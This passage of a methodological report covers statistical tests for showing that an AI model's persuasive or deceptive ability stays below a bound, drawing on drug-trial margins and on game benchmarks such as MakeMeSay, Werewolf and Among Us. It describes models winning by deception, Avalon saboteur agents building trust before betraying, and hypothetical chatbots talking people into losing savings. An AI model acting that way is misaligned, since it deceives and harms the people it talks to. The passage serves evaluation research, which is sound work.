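At $2.39 per conversation and $100 per voter, the bound is a lasting effect of 2.4 points. If ads cost $7 per voter, it rises to about 33 points. The bound falls if the manipulator doesn't have to pay for an audience, for example because it controls a chatbot that people already use. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 5 cents per conversation, which at $100 per voter gives a bound of 0.05 points.

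A low cost per voter also matters less if the method can't reach many people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield only about 5,500 votes. By the same estimates, a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, mainly because few people would volunteer to be persuaded. That conclusion could change as more people use chatbots daily, even if the model's arguments don't improve.

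### As persuasive as a skilled human

A developer that accepts any model no more persuasive than a capable person could still accept a persuasive model. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot won over about one participant in eight, yet it could have passed a fairly strict test of parity with the teacher. Its advantage over the teacher was 0.014 on a five-point scale, and the p-value of 0.601 implies a standard error of about 0.027. The data therefore rule out an advantage of more than about 0.06, a sixth of the video's effect.

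Parity with human persuaders is a reasonable bound if the number of willing listeners limits manipulation, because a model that argues as well as a person would then mostly replace the person. Parity is too lax if the limit is the number of persuaders. Suppose a canvasser costs $5 per conversation, a model costs 5 cents, and reaching people is free for both. The same budget buys 100 times as many conversations with the model, so an equally persuasive model would change 100 times as many minds. To keep the harm per dollar the same, the bound would have to be a hundredth of the canvasser's effect.

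Including recruitment costs narrows the cost gap between the canvasser and the model. In the unpaid Meta campaign, recruiting each participant cost about $3.63, which would bring the totals to $8.63 for the canvasser and $3.68 for the model. The bound would then be about 43 percent of the canvasser's effect. A bound equal to the canvasser's effect would still be too generous, but by much less than if only the cost of running the model were counted.

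The comparison also covers only one conversation. A model can talk to the same person every day for a year, which few canvassers would do. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiments did not test this.

### Taking a fraction of a known effect

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a deadly disease already has an effective treatment, it is unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not much worse. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose the margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as "not much worse". Researchers first estimate the existing drug's advantage over placebo from past trials and take the lower end of the 95% confidence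 interval as a cautious figure, called M1. They then use clinical judgement to decide how much of that benefit it would be acceptable to lose, which gives a smaller margin called M2.

The FDA describes how it applied this to reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The agency decided that a new drug had to preserve at least half of that lower limit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

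Half is the usual fraction in trials of this kind. The FDA acknowledges that this is partly for feasibility, since a stricter margin would usually require an impractically large trial. In comments on the agency's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective and often poorly understood. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, companies also complained that the draft defined M2 vaguely, and the final version offered no new definition.

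The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation closed in May 2026, is more explicit about the limits of this method. It warns that a fraction of a known effect is not in itself a clinical justification for a margin. If a drug has a very large benefit, losing half of it could still be unacceptable. For safety outcomes, which the FDA guidance doesn't cover, the agency wants a margin based on an acceptable increase in risk.

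Persuasion evaluations are much closer to safety trials. Drug trials use the fraction to protect a benefit, whereas a developer who allows a model half the effect of a known persuader accepts half of a possible harm. That may be sensible, but the developer still has to explain why half is tolerable.

The procedure also fails at the first step for campaign contact shortly before a general election, because the lower end of the interval is −0.29 points and there is no established effect to take a fraction of. For ballot measures, the lower end is 1.44 points. Half of that gives a bound of 0.72 points, which would require about 60,000 people per group to test.

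Developers can usefully copy the caution of drug researchers, who start from the low end of the known effect because an overestimate would make the margin too wide. They also have to argue that the effect in past trials still applies to current patients. A developer that uses a 2018 ad as its reference should likewise explain why the ad would work as well today.

### Lasting effects, behaviour and rare harms

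A bound on a persuasive effect has to apply at the time the harm would occur. A fraud victim may send money during the conversation, so the bound must cover the immediate effect. A vote may be months away, and much of the effect will have faded by then. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the effect of AI conversations remained after five to ten months.

Suppose a developer's bound is 1 point on election day, several months after the conversation. If about 15 percent of the effect survives until then, the developer could instead set a bound of 6.8 points on the immediate effect. But at the upper end of the interval for the lasting effect, about 26 percent survives, so a cautious developer would use 3.9 points. That test needs about 2,000 people per group, while testing the 1-point bound directly needs 31,000 per group at the follow-up. Testing the immediate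 effect works only if the new model's effects fade as quickly as the old one's did, and if nobody repeats the conversation or holds it in the week of the vote.

A belief may also never lead to action. Of the 12 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues combined, ten were of attitudes, one of intentions and one of behaviour. Some evaluators have not measured belief change at all. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, which is rarely correlated with how persuasive it actually is. We would learn little about harm from a bound on such ratings.

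Bounds on behavioural effects are easier to justify but often have to be much smaller, because the most worrying behaviours are rare. If 1 percent of people would fall for a scam anyway, a 1-percentage-point bound would allow a model to double the number of victims. Rare outcomes vary less, so a study using this bound needs only about 1,200 people per group. Limiting the increase in victims to 10 percent would require a bound of 0.1 points and about 122,000 people per group.

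A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. A model that talked one person in 1,000 into handing over their savings would have an average effect of 0.1 percentage points. It would probably pass a test with a 1-point bound, yet over 10 million conversations, 10,000 people would lose their savings.

Manipulators may be able to find the people who are easiest to persuade. A research summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017) describes a canvassing organisation that ran early experiments to identify persuadable voters. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, even though the average effect of campaign contact is close to zero. Developers therefore need separate bounds for the groups most at risk. They also need separate, stricter bounds for outcomes that people can't reverse, just as the FDA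 generally expects a stricter margin when a treatment failure would be irreversible.

### What each bound costs to test

The table shows the number of people needed for an upper-bound test of a yes/no outcome near 50 percent. It uses the formula from the previous section, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent error rate, and assumes the model's true effect is zero. The cost covers both groups at the $2.39 per participant that Chen and colleagues give for Prolific.

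| Bound in points | A known effect of about that size | People per group | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The conventional "small" effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 310 | $1,500 |
| 5 | What remained a month after the tuition conversations | 1,240 | $5,900 |
| 2 | The average 2018 campaign ad (2.3) | 7,700 | $37,000 |
| 1 | The average ad in 2020 races below the presidency (1.2) | 31,000 | $148,000 |
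| 0.5 | The highest plausible effect of late campaign contact in a general election (0.55) | 124,000 | $590,000 |

A careful study would often cost more than the table shows, because the median participant in the tuition experiment wrote only four messages, and a test of sustained manipulation would need much longer conversations. Medical regulators usually allow only a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a drug, and applying that standard here would increase the required sample sizes by about 27 percent. Adjusting for participants' initial opinions would reduce them.

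Even so, $148,000 is not much for a company that trains leading AI models, so a developer should have to explain why it can't afford to test a 1-point bound. Finding enough participants is a more serious obstacle. The 1-point test would use more than half of Prolific's active American users, and the half-point test would need more than twice as many as Prolific has. The cost argument can lead to bounds as low as 0.05 points, which would require more than 12 million people per group.

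A larger sample also won't let a model pass if its true effect is above the bound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, raised support for the tuition policy by 13 points compared with an unrelated video, more than any bound in the table. Developers of current models have little chance of passing such a test for immediate effects on political opinions when the comparison is neutral material. They could still test whether a new model is more persuasive than its predecessor, or whether it can produce a particular serious harm.

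### Who should choose the bound, and when?

Developers currently choose their own equivalence bound, the largest persuasive effect they will treat as negligible. Google DeepMind, for example, defines its own capability levels and alert thresholds, and reviews its framework at least once a year. Its staff know the models well and can judge which threats are realistic. But a wide bound saves the company money and makes its models easier to release, while other people bear most of the risk if it is too wide.

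In drug regulation, regulators and companies share the task of setting margins. The European Medicines Agency publishes recommended margins for some diseases and expects companies to follow them. For other diseases, the company proposes and justifies a margin, and the agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. AI regulators could publish bounds for the main areas of concern, such as elections and fraud, and let developers argue for different ones where the evidence supports them. Those consulted should include people whom manipulation is likely to hurt, because technical expertise cannot determine how many victims a society will accept.

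The developer should fix the bound before collecting any data. The European agency strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, because a company can hardly prove that the results didn't influence the change. Publishing the bound and the reasoning behind it in advance also lets critics object before anyone knows which bound would suit the developer. Keeping the bound secret wouldn't stop a developer from adjusting its model or its test until the result falls just below it, because the developer knows the bound either way. If publication would reveal something dangerous about the threat, the developer could deposit the bound with a regulator and release it with the results.

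The FDA may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of 52 percent of the benefit instead of 50. It is much less flexible about M1, because a drug that misses M1 may not work at all. A developer could similarly publish two bounds and treat a narrow miss of the stricter one as open to discussion.

### When the defensible bound is out of reach

Sometimes a study would need more people than anyone can recruit to test against the margin that the harm justifies. One view is that the developer should then report that it has not ruled out the capability. The European Medicines Agency takes this position on drugs. It says that if no feasible trial can exclude a difference that matters, researchers should acknowledge this rather than pick an arbitrary margin that they can achieve. For AI, this has the advantage that a developer gains nothing from running a weak study.

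The objection to a very small bound is that it could make clearing any model impossible. Developers would then apply the same safeguards to harmless and dangerous models, and the label "not ruled out" would no longer help anyone decide which models to worry about. Strict safeguards also have drawbacks, including refusals that frustrate people with legitimate reasons to ask for persuasive writing.

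The alternative is to accept a wider bound and rely on other evidence to cover the difference. The FDA's acceptance of a 50 percent loss in heart trials is partly such a compromise. The agency may also allow a wider margin if a drug has another important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European agency is stricter and doesn't let companies widen a margin at the planning stage for advantages they only expect to find.

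If a developer can't rule out effects as small as the bound requires, its other evidence has to address that specific gap. Suppose the defensible bound is 1 percentage point across 10 million conversations, but the developer can rule out only effects larger than 5 points. Limiting the model to 2 million persuasive conversations would keep the maximum number of people affected at 100,000, the same as under the original bound. That argument requires a reliable way to detect and count such conversations, and it fails if someone steals the model or the developer releases its weights. General statements that the model is well behaved, or that nobody has reported manipulation, would not address the gap.

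The two views conflict less if developers separate the claim about capability from the decision to release. In this example, the developer could report that it had ruled out an effect of 5 points but not one of 1 point, then argue that the limit on conversations makes release acceptable. Regulators could examine that limit and reopen the decision if it stopped working. They would have less reason to do so if the developer had widened the bound to 5 points and declared the capability absent.

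## How many games are needed to put a limit on deception or persuasion ability?

Games between AI models need no human participants, so an evaluator who wants a more precise answer can usually run more of them. Companies still sometimes publish a win rate without the number of games. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does this for MakeMeSay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to make another say a codeword. The attacker may not use the codeword, and it loses if the defender guesses the word or gets through 15 turns without saying it.

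Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its MakeMeSay games, and an earlier model, Grok 4, won 13 percent. The defender was a non-reasoning version of a weaker model, Grok 3 Mini. xAI described the game as a particularly simple test of manipulation and concluded from the low win rate that Grok 4.20 did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. It did not report the number of games, a confidence interval, or a win rate that would have changed its conclusion. It also tested only the single-agent version, although users can run Grok 4.20 as several agents working together.

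The reasoning has some force, because a model that rarely beats a weak opponent at a simple game is probably not an exceptional manipulator. Its strength depends on how far the true win rate could be from the observed 8 percent.

### What a win rate of 8 percent could mean

If a model has the same chance of winning every game, and the games are independent, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. Evaluators can then calculate an interval from just the number of wins and the number of games. All four results below would appear in a table as 0.08.

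| Wins | Games | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.5% to 35% |
| 4 | 50 | 3% to 19% |
| 8 | 100 | 4% to 15% |
| 80 | 1,000 | 6.5% to 9.8% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for low win rates than the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For one win in 12 games, the usual method gives a negative lower limit.

With 100 games per model, the fall from 13 to 8 percent would also be weak evidence that the newer model is less manipulative, because a gap that large would have a p-value of about 0.25. Detecting a difference between true rates of 8 and 13 percent with 80 percent power takes about 590 games per model.

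To rule out a capability, a test must show that the model's win rate is below a chosen upper bound. Suppose xAI had decided in advance that a win rate of 15 percent would be a concern. If the model's true rate is 8 percent, the test needs about 136 games to give it an 80 percent chance of passing, and the model passes if it wins 13 or fewer. With 100 games, the limit would be 8 wins, and the model would pass only 59 percent of the time. The number of games needed rises quickly as the bound approaches the true rate. Showing that a true rate of 8 percent is below 10 percent takes about 1,300 games.

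### When the model never wins

A model that loses every game could still have a win rate above zero. If its true rate is *p*, it loses all *n* games with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI system wins none of *n* games, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its win rate *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 games without a win, the limit is about 3 percent. With one win in *n* games the limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*.

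*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple video games, reports that every model lost all 25 of its attempts at a game called BoulderDash, and gives each model a 95% interval of 0 to 13% for its win rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 12%, which is slightly lower because the rule is one-sided and the published interval is two-sided. Either way, 25 straight losses are too few to rule out a 10% win rate.

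If the developer plans a test that allows no wins, a model that rarely wins may still fail it. Ruling out a 5 percent win rate this way takes 59 straight losses, and a model with a true rate of only 1 percent would win at least one of those games 45 percent of the time. A plan of 124 games that allows up to two wins is just as strict, but the same model would pass it 87 percent of the time. The developer has to choose the plan before the first game, because adding games only after an unwelcome win makes false reassurance more likely.

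### Stopping early without cheating

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe how to test for an upper bound on a model's success rate by counting its successes. If the true win rate were 15 percent, a model would win 8 or fewer of 100 games only about 3 percent of the time, so an evaluator who sees 8 wins can conclude that the rate is below 15 percent. They also applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

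They also adjust for testing several capabilities at once. One of their methods, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so a developer that tests ten capabilities would use 0.5 percent for each. The limit after no wins then rises from 3/*n* to 5.3/*n*.

Playing a fixed number of games can be wasteful, because the answer is sometimes obvious early on. But a developer can't simply run the ordinary test now and then and stop once the model passes. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold rises from 5 percent to roughly 13 percent. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald invented, allows a check after every game. With a threshold of 15 percent and an expected rate of 8 percent, it works as follows:

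1. The evaluator starts with a score of 1.
2. After each game, the evaluator multiplies the score by the probability of that result at an 8 percent win rate, divided by its probability at 15 percent. A win multiplies the score by 0.08/0.15, or 0.53, and a loss multiplies it by 0.92/0.85, or 1.08.
3. If the score reaches 16, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below 15 percent. If it falls to 0.21, the evaluator stops without clearing the model.

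The two limits come from the error rates. The upper limit is 0.80/0.05, the chance of clearing a model that wins 8 percent of games divided by the chance of clearing one that wins 15 percent. The lower limit is 0.20/0.95. A model that loses every game is cleared after 36 games, and each win delays that by about nine games. If the true win rate is 8 percent, the test lasts about 85 games on average instead of 136. This 38 percent saving is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A single run can last much longer than the average, so a developer still needs to plan for a long run.

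The saving depends on the expected rate, which the evaluator has to guess. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on testing automated cars, criticises this choice as arbitrary and warns that it strongly affects the amount of testing. In the MakeMeSay example, if the evaluator had guessed the true rate correctly, the test would need about 38 games on average for a model with a rate of 5 percent and about 175 for a model with a rate of 10 percent.

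More flexible sequential tests average over many possible effect sizes instead of relying on a single guess, but they can be hard to adapt to a rule-out claim. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) develops one and proposes a version for showing that an effect exceeds a margin. According to the paper, it remains unclear how to control false positives when the aim is to show that an effect does not exceed the margin. Before using such a test, a developer should simulate it with the true effect set at the margin to check how often it wrongly clears a model.

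### How little a clean record says about rare events

A few hundred games are enough to measure a win rate of several percent, but some harms are much rarer, such as a model talking one person in 1,000 into handing over their savings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test record with no failures should change an evaluator's beliefs about such rare events. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur's main examples are sets of harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to games.

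Suppose a model gives no harmful responses in 520 trials, and the evaluator wants to know whether its true rate is 0.1 percent or half that. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean record is under each:

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the record favored neither rate. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the record should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 44 percent.

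The same 520 trials are much more informative about common harms. If the two candidate rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, seeing no harmful responses lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 7 percent. One harmful response would still favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at a rate of 1 percent. With no harmful responses in 520 trials, the upper limit is 0.57 percent, so the trials rule out a rate of 1 percent but provide little evidence about rates of 0.1 percent and below.

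The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking the higher and lower rates are equally likely. That regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

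Making a test more discriminating can help much more than making it larger. In one of Kaur's invented cases, an expert's attempt to provoke harm succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that elicit no harm in a passive test of the 0.1 percent rate. But if the expert also succeeds 85 percent of the time against acceptable models, even five failed attempts provide less evidence than that single failure did.

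To estimate the first of these success rates, evaluators need a model known to have the capability. xAI could have had a strong MakeMeSay player attack the same defender. If that player won 60 percent of its games, Grok 4.20's 8 percent win rate would be fairly reassuring about this skill. If the strong player won only 10 percent, the setup would hardly distinguish strong attackers from weak ones, and playing more games would not help.

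Kaur's calculations depend on counting trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt. Similarly, a 15-turn MakeMeSay conversation is one game.

### Why 100 games may be worth fewer

Games that share a feature, such as a codeword or an opponent, tend to have similar results, so the design effect from persuasion studies also applies to them. xAI does not give the number of codewords it used. Suppose there were ten, with ten games each and an intracluster correlation of 0.1. The 100 games would then give about as much information as 53 independent games, and the interval around 8 percent would widen from 4–15 percent to about 3–18 percent. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

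Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

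In team games, evaluators can accidentally count the same result several times. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Google DeepMind and Kaggle use to decide which models play each other next. In two-against-two games, the software compared each player with both opponents, recording four results for every game. Counting a result four times makes the standard error half as large as it should be. In simulations of the two team games, counting each game once reduced the share of model pairs that seemed settled but were in the wrong order from 1.68 to 0.26 percent of settled pairs in one game and from 0.43 to 0.03 percent in the other. The mistake did not affect the published ratings, which count each game once.

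Testing models under the same conditions can also be useful. Plomecka and colleagues often play a game twice from the same random starting point, with the two models swapping positions, so that neither benefits from a lucky start. Intervals calculated by keeping these pairs of games together had an average width of 13.8 rating points, practically the same as in their main results.

Memory is a more serious problem because it makes games depend on one another. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five AI agents played 188 games of Avalon, a hidden-role game in which a few players secretly sabotage the others' missions. The study was designed to let the agents remember earlier games and develop reputations. Saboteurs that reasoned at greater length let early missions succeed to build trust in 75 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for those that reasoned less. But one early betrayal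 can influence dozens of later games, so the independent unit is closer to a whole series of games than to a single game. A formula that assumes 188 independent games would give an interval that is too narrow.

Debates in front of human judges combine several kinds of clustering. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each rated by five people. The model's win rate of 51.2 percent equals 256 of 500 verdicts and can't come from a whole number of wins in 100 debates.

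If all 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47 to 56 percent. If the five raters of a debate always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results, and the interval would run from about 41 to 61 percent. The correct width is probably between these two, before allowing for differences between the debaters. If the model's true win rate varied from one debater to another with a standard deviation of 15 points, even unlimited debates with these 20 people would leave a margin of about 7 points either side when estimating its win rate against experienced debaters in general.

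Belluzzo and colleagues describe the model as competitive overall, which is fair, but showing that it was as good as the humans would take a much larger study. If its true win rate is exactly 50 percent, it takes about 860 independent debates to show that the rate is within 5 percentage points of 50 percent.

### Converting rating gaps into games

When many models play each other, evaluators usually report Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the gap between two players matters. The stronger player's expected win rate is:

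$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

A gap of 50 points means a win rate of about 57 percent. The table shows how many independent games between two models are needed to detect a gap of a given size, and how many are needed to show that a supposedly stronger model is not ahead by that much. Both counts assume 80 percent power and no draws.

| Elo gap | Stronger model's win rate | Games to detect the gap | Games to rule out the gap, if the models are truly equal |
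|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 98 | 75 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 | 300 |
| 25 | 54% | 1,520 | 1,190 |
| 10 | 51% | 9,500 | 7,500 |

In most of the kinds of game that Plomecka and colleagues used, any two models played each other at most 40 times. With only those 40 results, a 50-point rating gap would be detected about 15% of the time. The ratings are much more precise because they also use each model's results against all the others. Each of the 39 models played between 3,739 and 10,774 games across ten kinds of game, which gave 95% intervals 11 to 17 points wide. But neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking were at most 9 points apart, and their intervals often overlapped.

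The researchers acknowledge that they did not use a power calculation to set their target numbers of games. Their software also runs fewer games between two models once there is enough evidence of which is stronger. This saved about 62 percent of the games and suits a leaderboard, but ruling out a capability depends on how much stronger a model could be. A developer would need to keep running games until the upper end of the interval for that difference was below the developer's threshold.

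Elo ratings measure players only relative to each other. Adding the same constant to every rating leaves the predicted results unchanged, so "below 1,600" is not a usable threshold. A developer would have to choose a fixed reference player, such as an older model it has already judged safe, and rule out the new model leading it by a specified number of points.

How evaluators calculate ratings can also add noise. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, rated 18 models on deception using a text version of a video game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. They updated the ratings after every game, by up to 32 points. With updates that large, a model's rating in evenly matched games fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 50 points, however many games it plays. Fitting the ratings to all the results at once, as Plomecka and colleagues did,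 avoids this problem.

### How precise are studies of hidden-role games?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with randomly chosen models, so each model was an impostor about 230 times. They published 90% and 95% intervals and found that reasoning models were much better deceivers than the others. The two impostors in each game win or lose together, so each model's record also depends on its partners.

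Many studies are far smaller. *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) compares models over ten games per setting, and its main results table has no intervals. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester to the usual two sides, uses 60 games, ten for each combination of model and condition. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) uses 30 matches for each of eight set-ups, and *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark for lying and lie detection, uses 100 games overall.

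In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eight models play 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf, the largest set of such games. Each model was a werewolf, one of the two hidden killers, about 7,900 times. They also ran tests of 500 games each to compare versions of the rules. The table shows how precisely each study could measure a 50 percent win rate if every game or appearance were independent.

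| Study | Games or appearances behind one win rate | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| *WereWolf-Plus* and *Triadic Werewolf* | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* | 30 | 33% to 67% |
| *WOLF* | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, impostors | 230 | 44% to 56% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, rule tests | 500 | 46% to 54% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, werewolves | 7,900 | 49% to 51% |

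Ten games may be enough to show that the software works or to find interesting behaviour, but they can't rule out an ability to deceive or persuade. A model that lost all ten could still have a true win rate of 26 percent.

Even the largest study could not separate every pair of models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had an Elo rating of 124 (interval 116 to 132) and GPT-5.2 had 122 (115 to 130). To see what a smaller study would have found, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 games from their data. The full data contained no contradictory loops, in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, but the samples contained about two on average.

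The rule tests show that a study with 500 games per condition can still mislead. When the player in the Doctor role could no longer protect itself, the villagers' win rate went from 73.4 to 72.4 percent, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues called the effect negligible. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 6.5 points to a rise of about 4.5. They also counted a difference between 60.6 and 56.7 percent as part of their success in balancing the game, although that difference could be due to chance too. Results from pilot studies can be much less certain. *Lies We Can See* (2026) settled on two impostors and six crewmates for its version of Among Us because the impostors won two of five trial matches. The interval for that win rate runs from 12 to 77 percent.

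Evaluators also need to know what an ordinary player would score in the same role. When one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, controlled all eight players under the final Werewolf rules, the werewolves won about 43 percent of games. A 43 percent win rate as a werewolf therefore doesn't indicate weak deception, though it would be a poor score for a villager. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues account for this by estimating each model's contribution separately for each role. A developer that tests only deception should base its bound on the werewolf results, because an average over all roles would combine skill at lying with skill at detecting lies.

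Playing more games doesn't correct for faulty ones. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) warns that evaluators can reach a wrong conclusion even from many games if they don't track errors, leaked information, overloaded servers and the default moves that software makes when a model fails to answer. In the Werewolf games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, a model that repeatedly gave an unreadable answer forfeited its turn. If technical failures often make a skilled deceiver forfeit, extra games will only narrow the interval around a win rate that is too low.

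## How often do published AI risk evaluations report the uncertainty a rule-out claim needs?

Readers can check a claim that a model is not dangerously persuasive or deceptive only if they can at least roughly repeat the equivalence test. This requires six pieces of information.

| What the report should give | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The sample size of each group | Without it, nobody can estimate even a rough interval. |
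| The unit of analysis, such as people, games or topics | A thousand conversations with three persuaders carry far less information than a thousand independent ones. |
| The estimate for each comparison | "No significant difference" could describe a gap of zero or of several points. |
| The interval and its level | Its upper end shows how large the effect could be. |
| The bound, and when the developer fixed it | A developer that chooses a bound afterwards can choose one that the model passes. |
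| Every model version and outcome tested | Otherwise the developer could report only the most favourable result. |

The bias from reporting only the lowest of several estimates is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer runs a separate study of each of five equally persuasive versions of a model and reports only the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 1.2 standard errors too low. With 2,000 people per group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 18 points, this makes the model look 0.7 points less persuasive than it is, an error equal to a third of a 2-point bound.

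A developer could report all six items in a few sentences. For example, it could write that it compared its new model with the old one using 2,000 people per model, each of whom had one conversation about one of ten policies. It could then report that the new model moved opinion by 0.4 points more on a 0–100 scale (90% interval −0.5 to 1.3). Finally, it could state that it registered a bound of 2 points before recruiting anyone, and that it tested one version of the model and one outcome. Readers could then see that the upper end of the interval is below the bound.

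### Counts from neighbouring fields

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many persuasion or deception evaluations report these six things. Until recently, there were few persuasion studies to count. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues found only seven eligible studies that compared language models with human persuaders. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative results had too little power, but that doesn't show how many reports omit any of the six. The nearest counts come from other kinds of AI evaluation.

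The largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even those papers may not have reported enough for a rule-out claim, since a paper could qualify with a significance test and no bound. The 16 percent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was only moderate, at 0.52 across all the questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

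I expect this figure to apply better to social games than to human persuasion studies. Researchers who build games for language models often publish at the same kind of conference, and some of the Werewolf studies described earlier reported win rates without intervals. Academic persuasion researchers mostly come from fields where reporting intervals is routine. The review also leaves out developers' own reports, which no conference has reviewed, and everything published since 2024.

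Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined 28 sets of results from studies of whether hiring software treats groups fairly. In 21 of them (75 percent), the researchers gave only a point estimate, a single number with no indication of how much it might vary. Only three of the other seven included confidence intervals for any of their results.

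Hiring research often compares a result with a threshold, as a rule-out claim does. A common rule of thumb treats a hiring process as unfair if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. Wilson and colleagues point out that a tool with an average ratio of 85 percent can still fall below 80 percent in many individual cases, and that this happens more often when its results vary more. Similarly, a model whose average persuasive effect is just below a bound can exceed it on many topics if the effect varies between topics. But we can't use 28 sets of academic results on hiring to estimate what share of AI developers leave out their intervals.

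### Claims that two models are equivalent

The closest match in form to a rule-out claim comes from model compression, which reduces the resources needed to run a model, usually by storing its weights less precisely. People who release compressed models often say the loss in quality is negligible. This is an equivalence claim, much like a claim that a new model is no more persuasive than its predecessor.

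In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number describing the result, such as the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original. Five claims came with too little information for a numerical assessment. No source released the individual answers behind its claim, so outsiders could not rerun the comparison.

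The audit doesn't establish what share of the claims were underpowered. With a margin of 2 percentage points for every claim, only one of the 11 that Singh could assess had too few test questions, and even that finding depended on an assumption about how often the two models disagreed. An earlier version put the number at four, but it used the observed differences as margins. Singh withdrew that figure because nobody had set those differences as a standard.

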